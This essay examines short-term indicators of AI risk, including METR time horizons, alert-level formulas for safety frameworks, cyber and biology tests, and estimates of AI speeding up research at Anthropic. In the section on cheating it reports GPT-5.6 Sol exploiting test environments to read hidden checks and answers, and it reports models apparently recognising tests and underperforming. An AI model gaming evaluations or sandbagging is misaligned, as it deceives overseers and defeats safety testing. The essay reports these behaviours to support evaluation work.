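If short-term indicators could settle long-range disputes, people who disagree about AI risk by 2100 should be able to name an event before 2030 that would bring their forecasts together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups of 11 people to find one. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. The groups read, argued and forecast for eight weeks in spring 2023. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, and the concerned group 31.

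The median sceptic initially gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Even so, they calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

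The starting probabilities are part of the reason. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% would move to 20% only after seeing an event about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The invented indicator is only eight times as likely.

The groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether research on aligning AI with human intentions would succeed. For the sceptics, the most informative questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though often discussed, were not very informative for either group.

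The groups also disagreed little about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, including how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

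Evidence about capability may not narrow such a dispute. Suppose two officials both give a 20% chance of a crossing, but one thinks half of all crossings would end in catastrophe and the other thinks 1% would. They therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 0.2%. If the invented indicator fires, their figures rise to 33% and 0.7%, and the gap between them more than triples. If it does not fire, their figures fall to 2.6% and 0.05%. Averaged over both results, the expected gap is still 9.8 points.

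These findings are strong evidence against waiting for indicators to produce agreement about catastrophe, but weaker evidence against using them to decide on safeguards. After an alarm, the two officials would agree that a crossing had become likely, and each could then consider whether a particular measure was worthwhile. One sceptic in the study saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% risk of most of humanity dying.

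The study is also small, and the researchers recruited people because they disagreed. The participants may also have misjudged what would change their minds. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the project said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Events outside a prepared list of indicators can evidently change forecasts too.

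### Matching indicators to disputes

Officials can choose indicators that address parts of the argument, even if no single result can settle all of it. Sarma and colleagues group indicators into five domains and link each to a disputed question.

| Domain | What to watch | Disputed question |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests where memorised answers don't help | Can today's methods produce general reasoning, or do they have basic limits? |
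| Automation of AI research | The share of research and engineering tasks that AI does, and its contribution to new lines of research | Could AI-assisted research compress later progress into a short time? |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity gains, how deeply firms adopt AI, and national statistics | How long after AI becomes capable will the economy change? |
| Investment in computing power | The cost of training runs, and whether models keep improving as it rises | Do returns diminish at very large scale? |
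| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of skills relevant to national security, such as cyberattacks and biology | Can models carry out dangerous operations, or only supply knowledge? |

The table helps officials avoid using evidence about one dispute to settle another. For instance, research inside AI companies could accelerate without visibly changing the economy, so stable labour statistics would be poor evidence that it wasn't accelerating.

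Scores on reasoning tests do badly on several of the five criteria. The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles so that memorised answers won't help. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85% on the second version. Sarma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected better abstract reasoning or better ways of handling that kind of puzzle, so the score doesn't separate the scenarios well.

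Their table of domains nevertheless places leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, and by September Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. Outsiders can at least see the scores of released models. But nobody knows how far a given score is from a dangerous capability, so the warning time is unclear. Reasoning scores are therefore more useful to forecasters than to ministers, who could base few decisions on them.

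The share of AI research that AI does is a more promising indicator, though it doesn't separate the scenarios perfectly either. The share could rise without any acceleration, because companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace. The warning time depends on how suddenly AI speeds up research, which is itself in dispute. Officials could have years if the speedup grows gradually from slight to dramatic, but months or weeks if a feedback loop starts inside one company.

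At present the indicator also does poorly on visibility and resistance to gaming. Companies hold the data, and much of the public evidence comes from their own researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. If a restriction depended on the figure, they would have an incentive to understate it. Governments could reduce both problems by requiring a common definition and letting outsiders check the numbers. The indicator does bear on a decision, because Sarma and colleagues say governments should revise plans that assume AGI is far away if it passes 50%.

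However, they warn against letting indicators trigger a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners can't fully foresee. Yet they also recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. The two recommendations are compatible if the automatic step is small. For example, a government could commit to reviewing its plans within a month of the signal and still use its judgement about whether to halt training.

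## Capability tests as short-term warnings

A sign such as AI completing several-week software projects can prompt a review only if someone tests for it early enough. Google DeepMind built this idea into its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities introduced in 2024. The company defines capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets the pass mark below the critical level, so a pass means that a model could reach that level before the next round of tests. This gives DeepMind time to put safeguards in place before a model reaches the critical level.

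### Where to set the alert level

The pass mark, or alert level, has to allow for the worst case, in which a model falls just short of it on the day of a test. The developer learns nothing until the next test and then still needs the full response time, while models keep improving. If the measured ability doubles at a steady rate, the highest safe setting is

alert level = threshold ÷ 2^((test interval + response time) ÷ doubling time)

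In an invented example, the threshold is a task time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. If the developer tests every three months and needs six months to respond, models can improve for up to nine months after the last reassuring result. The first column of results below shows the alert level for that case, and the other two show the level if the developer tests monthly or prepares well enough to respond in two months.

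| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months, 6-month response | Monthly tests, 6-month response | Tests every 3 months, 2-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 68 hours | 84 hours | 102 hours |
| 4 months | 35 hours | 50 hours | 70 hours |
| 2 months | 7 hours | 15 hours | 30 hours |

A low alert level burdens the developer because it triggers the response for models far below the threshold. If the doubling time were two months, the developer would have to start responding at 7 hours, about 4% of the 167-hour threshold. Responding faster helps more than testing more often, which is another reason to prepare.

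The calculation fails if progress speeds up after the developer has set the level. With a doubling time of four months, the developer sets the level at 35 hours and expects models to reach the threshold nine months after passing it. If the doubling time then falls to two months, they will take only 4.5 months. If models pass 35 hours just after a test, the developer finds out at the next test, three months later, and has 1.5 months left for a response that takes six.

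A doubling time of two months is plausible. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But he adds that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. A developer looking at the trend last February would have had some reason to choose either 35 hours or 7.

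Scheduling tests by progress instead of by the calendar is a partial remedy. The first version of DeepMind's framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts gains from better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Tests would then become more frequent when progress sped up, but responding to their results would take as long as before.

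The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, however, that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Going from 35 hours to 70 might take a much smaller or larger advance than going from 70 to 140. A developer could allow for this with an extra safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

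Many companies haven't yet chosen a margin. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and every one scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable. The companies often define thresholds with words such as "severe" but don't explain how to measure severity, so no one can work out an alert level from those thresholds.

### What METR's time horizons show

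*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the task time horizon, and METR has updated its estimates since. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates a model's horizon. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, then finds the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

The choice between 50% and 80% matters a great deal. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the first figure were exactly 16, a curve of METR's type through both points would be

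chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length in hours ÷ 16)

On this curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of up to about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. METR has no data to confirm figures this far along the curve, but they give a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for the model to complete them more reliably.

Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. This is a good objection to predictions that AI will soon replace engineers, but a weaker one to using the horizon as a warning of misuse, because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. The 50% horizon could therefore be too strict a test of danger for cyberattacks, where an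 attacker may lose little by failing. A higher success rate is more relevant for someone growing a pathogen, because each failure uses up weeks and materials.

METR published its latest results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new suite includes more open-ended and much longer tasks than the old one (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

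Forecasters hadn't expected this so soon. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and only a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

If 167 hours were a dangerous threshold, the alert level would already have been passed. The formula puts that level at 30 hours for a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a working week is about 40 hours. From 40 hours, the threshold would be another 2.1 doublings away, or about seven and a half months. But those months began when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, more than two months before METR published. A government that began a six-month response on the day of publication would have finished about a month after the threshold was reached.

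Nobody has shown that a 167-hour horizon is dangerous, and METR's update gives a reason to doubt that horizons alone could show this. Models did poorly on two sets of tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations they designed useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Judgement is therefore improving too, from a much lower starting point, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such abilities to remain hard to establish.

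### Cyber and biology tests

The AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack. A range test resembles a real attack more closely than a set of questions does, because the model has to get from one stage to the next without help.

The institute's latest published finding concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews OpenAI's safety report on the model. The institute placed it at the frontier for cyber ability, while Irregular, a security company, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. So two competent testers can disagree about whether a model has advanced at all. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level on its cyber risk scale, and thezvi suggests that a further level might be useful. Without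 one, better results can't trigger a new warning under OpenAI's own policy.

A range can also make attacks look easier than they are. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR itself acknowledges, including that few of the tasks penalize mistakes. Any range without active defenders would have the same problem, because at a real company a clumsy move that alerts security staff could end the attack.

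The most direct evidence on biology comes from a 2025 randomised trial that compared novices doing laboratory work with and without help from language models. The mid-2025 models made no statistically significant difference to the trial's primary outcome. The trial is better evidence than a written test because a model can answer questions about laboratory methods correctly without enabling a beginner to use those methods.

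But a null result doesn't rule out meaningful help. Suppose that 5 of 100 novices finish a difficult procedure without a model and 10 of 100 finish it with one. The success rate would have doubled, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Trials of difficult procedures therefore need many participants, and they take months. By the time the results of this trial came out, companies had replaced the models it tested. The trial helps check whether written tests exaggerate the danger, but trials of this kind are too slow to give warning about the next model.

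### Tests that run out of hard tasks

To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails. METR's earlier suite had 228 tasks, and Metavert reports that only 5 of them take people 16 hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated by February, even though METR had expanded it only weeks earlier.

The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. The alert level of 35 hours and the threshold of 167 are only 2.25 doublings apart. The confidence interval was therefore wider than the gap in which the developer was supposed to act. Lee reports that David Rein of METR said the organisation really meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

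An official then has to decide which end of the interval to act on. With an alert level of 35 hours, the top of the interval would have triggered the alert in February, while the bottom was far below it. Acting on the top catches more real crossings but also produces more false alarms. The top seems the better choice for a measure that is easy to reverse. If the measure is a halt to training, an interval this wide justifies little more than an urgent request for harder tests.

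New tasks restore some precision but also change the scale. When METR expanded its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In the nine-month example, that alone would lower the alert level from 29 hours to 20, although no model had changed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A law that set a threshold in hours would have to specify the version of the test.

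A test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning has also become too easy to give a precise result. This ability matters because companies read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra solves nearly the whole suite, so its 50% time horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

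METR has also tried a measure that is less likely to stop working as models improve. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 per attempt, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively.

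Any further gain raises the score, so a better model can nearly always score higher. But the trial covered one contest, and the models it tested are older than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran a related test itself, and thezvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra's result a huge jump and a sign of how quickly a model can go from giving little help to giving a great deal.

### Models that cheat or recognise the test

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

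METR warned that the time horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. In a hypothetical case, a model given 20 tasks of a certain length solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Is the 50% horizon longer than these tasks? |
|---|---|---|
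| Count it as failure | 40% | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | Yes |
| Count it as success | 70% | Yes |

Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures a different ability, finding and exploiting bugs, which is relevant to a cyber threshold. A high cheating rate is itself a warning. METR published these findings under an agreement that let OpenAI's communications and legal teams review and approve the post, which is a weak arrangement for a warning that could delay a product.

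A model can also distort a test by doing badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* says AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better during tests. This mainly undermines tests of how a model tends to behave, but METR thinks capable models may also hold back on tests of ability. METR is looking into more realistic simulations and ways of detecting when a model is reasoning about being tested.

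thezvi's best guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some capability tests and underperformed on them, whether or not it did so deliberately. OpenAI found more signs that the model recognised tests than it had with GPT-6 Astra. The model's scores on OpenAI's high-level biology tests fell slightly, yet an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because the groups used different tests and OpenAI had adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, which could also have lowered some scores.

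Even the possibility that models hold back on tests makes a good result less reassuring. In the earlier example, when an indicator with an 80% hit rate gave no alarm, the probability of a crossing fell from 20% to about 5%. If models hold back often enough to halve the hit rate, it falls only to 14%. An alarm would still be informative, since a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats.

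### Models that outsiders haven't tested

METR regularly measures public models, but it says that because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model only some time after release or skip it. Meanwhile, companies work with newer models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

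The formula should add this delay to the test interval and the response time. If a company uses a model for three months before outsiders can test it, the nine months in the example become twelve, and the alert level at a doubling time of four months falls from 35 hours to 21. The delay does no harm when the danger arises from public use, because the public doesn't have the model yet. It matters for theft and for AI research inside the company, which can begin as soon as the company has the model. Only tests by the company itself, or by outsiders with early access, can give warning of those dangers.

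### How a small budget delays a warning

Harder tests are also more expensive, and *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models what happens when testers can't afford them. Bova assumed that AI systems double their time horizon every seven months, and simulated a round of tests every three months from 2025 to 2030. He estimated from METR's data that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run. He defined a full evaluation as one that includes tasks ranging from those a system solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. In the simulation, testers who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first.

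His cost estimate implies that even small savings substantially reduce the range of difficulty a test can cover. If every doubling in task length doubles the cost, the longest tasks account for about half of the bill. Halving the budget therefore removes roughly the last doubling of difficulty, and cutting it to a quarter removes the last two.

Bova compared two ways of turning the remaining results into a warning. One was a weighted score, which extends the usual percentage of tasks solved by giving more points for harder tasks. It worked only with close to a full budget. With less, the simulated systems passed the danger level well before the score did, and the score was more likely to never trigger a warning. This happened because a system can't earn points on tasks that the testers have left out. The other method was METR's curve, which uses results on easier tasks to estimate how the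 system would do on harder ones. It showed no such delay, even under large budget cuts.

Bova's warning about the weighted score seems sound, but his evidence for METR's curve, which he recommends using more widely, is less convincing. His simulated systems succeeded and failed according to a curve of the same shape, and he gave them all the same slope, although he found that slopes vary considerably in the real data. When METR had few long tasks left for Claude Opus 4.6, its curve produced an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A cheap evaluation with METR's method may therefore avoid a consistent delay but still give an estimate too imprecise to act on.

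### Real work inside AI companies

Naam raises a more basic objection, that the tests exaggerate what AI can do. He compares METR's horizons with records of work that OpenAI and Google employees give to AI agents. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

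OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

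These numbers are compatible with Naam's slow growth at 80%, even though they look like rapid progress. If the two groups represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve like METR's can fit each month's pair of figures.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This is a crude calculation from two data points a month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Tracking only the 80% horizon would show little change, even though the 50% horizon follows a trend not far behind METR's.

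METR and the forecasters had anticipated part of Naam's point. METR times its tasks with people who are generally skilled but new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that METR expected someone familiar with the work to be up to ten times faster. *AI 2027* used METR's definition and warned that real tasks could differ. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of about three between METR's trend and OpenAI's records. A steady trend doubling every four months would close that gap in seven months. Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His case therefore depends mostly on the slower growth he finds.

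That growth is hard to measure from company records. OpenAI cautions, as Infobae notes, that part of its improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rate could rise because researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more suitable work, or fall because they come to trust agents with harder work, which would hide real progress. METR avoids this problem by giving successive models comparable tasks, though those tasks are less realistic.

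The comparison suggests that warnings based on METR's horizon will usually come early. A 33-fold gap in task length puts the warning about five doublings early, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. That is acceptable for starting a review or funding preparation, but a poor basis for a halt. Company records could serve as a second, later signal, provided that outsiders can check how the company counts.

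How far Naam's finding applies also depends on the danger. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Much of the work in an AI laboratory can't be checked so quickly, since a researcher may wait weeks to learn whether an idea was any good. Breaking into a computer is closer to the tasks METR uses, because the attacker knows at once whether it has worked. A horizon measured on those tasks could therefore exaggerate AI's ability to do research but be about right for its ability to hack.

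## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

A developer who sets an alert level for cyber or biological tests has to assume how fast models will improve, and AI may be changing that rate. If AI systems help build their successors, doubling times shorten and every warning leaves less time to respond than planned. *Research acceleration*, the factor by which using AI speeds up AI development, therefore matters for all the other indicators.

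Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that if each model arrives sooner than the last, the developer also has less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. Suppose one generation takes six months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The developer would have six months to check the first model but less than two to check the fourth.

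### METR's study at Anthropic

METR got a closer look at research inside an AI company than outsiders usually do. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and it published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

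Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, records of code changes, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. In a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most about the subject. This helped it understand the data but may also have drawn it towards the company's interpretation. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

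The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also drew on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

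Warning time varies greatly across that range. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example expected models to take nine months to get from its 35-hour alert level to a 167-hour threshold, and it needed six months to respond. The table shows what happens if models then improve faster than the developer expected.

| Actual pace ÷ expected pace | Time from alert level to threshold | If the developer responds at once | If it learns three months late |
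|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6.9 months | Ready about a month early | 2.1 months too late |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months too late | 4.5 months too late |
| 3 | 3 months | 3 months too late | 6 months too late |

### Turning a rate of progress into a factor

The factor of 1.9 comes from dividing one slope by another:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

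*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's reworking of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

An unusually slow earlier period would exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 20 points a year, the same recent progress would give an acceleration factor of 1.45. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's rate from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

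As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore a better guide than the interval.

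A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year, and then one unusually large model adds another 10. The company gains 25 points that year, 1.7 times its earlier rate, but returns to 15 the year after. The jump shortens warning time once, whereas a lasting speedup shortens it for every later threshold.

Anthropic's public models alone could support the first reading, with a jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. Unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that adding newer internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The lower figure is from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

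dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. Two of the internal entries share dates with public models, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of those models. If so, the new points are less independent than they look.

Even a real change in the trend takes time to detect. If the rate rises from 15 points a year to 29, models are only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. In spring 2026, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). He used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons to predict that Mythos would have an 80% horizon of around six hours. Naam later gave a figure of four hours for an early version. The shortfall is only about half a doubling, but it is a reason not to assume that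 a gain on the index means an equal gain on other tests.

AECI also consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, and Naam's comparison with company records suggests that ability at everyday research work has grown more slowly. But METR saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had recently risen further.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

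A company can progress faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI reported in April strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People can invent a better training method without much help from AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and Brinsa reports that one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

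On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, METR's estimate of research acceleration is lower than 2. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be progressing at 1.2 times that old rate. AI therefore multiplies progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 for an overall factor of 1.3, and 2.1 for an overall factor of 3.

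Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

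The second reason can be put as a formula. If a task took a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

A twelvefold speedup in the staff's own work would double the company's overall speed if that work had taken up about 55% of the time and everything else, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before. So the polls and METR's estimate don't necessarily conflict, but the polls provide little evidence about which overall figure is right.

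Critics had complained about such polls before. In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, asked what question Anthropic had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering. It also asked the company to acknowledge if the survey was low-effort, and to state its own view of the speed-up. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that.

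The growth in staff's answers between polls might still be informative if they exaggerated by the same factor each time. But nobody has shown that they did, and enthusiasm for a new model could by itself raise the answers in the next poll.

Records of work avoid some of these problems but raise others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies output per researcher more than doubled, if a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025. But AI-written code may be longer or worse, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

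Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. In an extrapolation quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

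A 26% share would not by itself explain a doubling. Even if Claude did that 26% of the work instantly, the formula gives an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. The rest would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. An official who watched only the automated share would therefore miss much of the acceleration.

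### Earlier readings and Anthropic's own threshold

METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for a similar mistake in May. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

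In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR recommended better surveys and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic had presented the available evidence.

By August, Anthropic was close to a threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress", has two conditions, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs. Before it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to make its models harder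 to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

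In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November, nearly four months later. In the hypothetical example with a speed-up of 2, that delay would use up most of the 4.5 months of warning.

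The estimates published or reported during 2026 are hard to compare, because they measure different things.

| When | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | About 1.4 | Speed of research engineering (*My picture of the present in AI*) |
| Shortly before Mythos was announced | About 1.6 | The same, at OpenAI and Anthropic (*My picture of the present in AI*) |
| April–June | More than 2 | Output per researcher, inferred from merged code (Kwa) |
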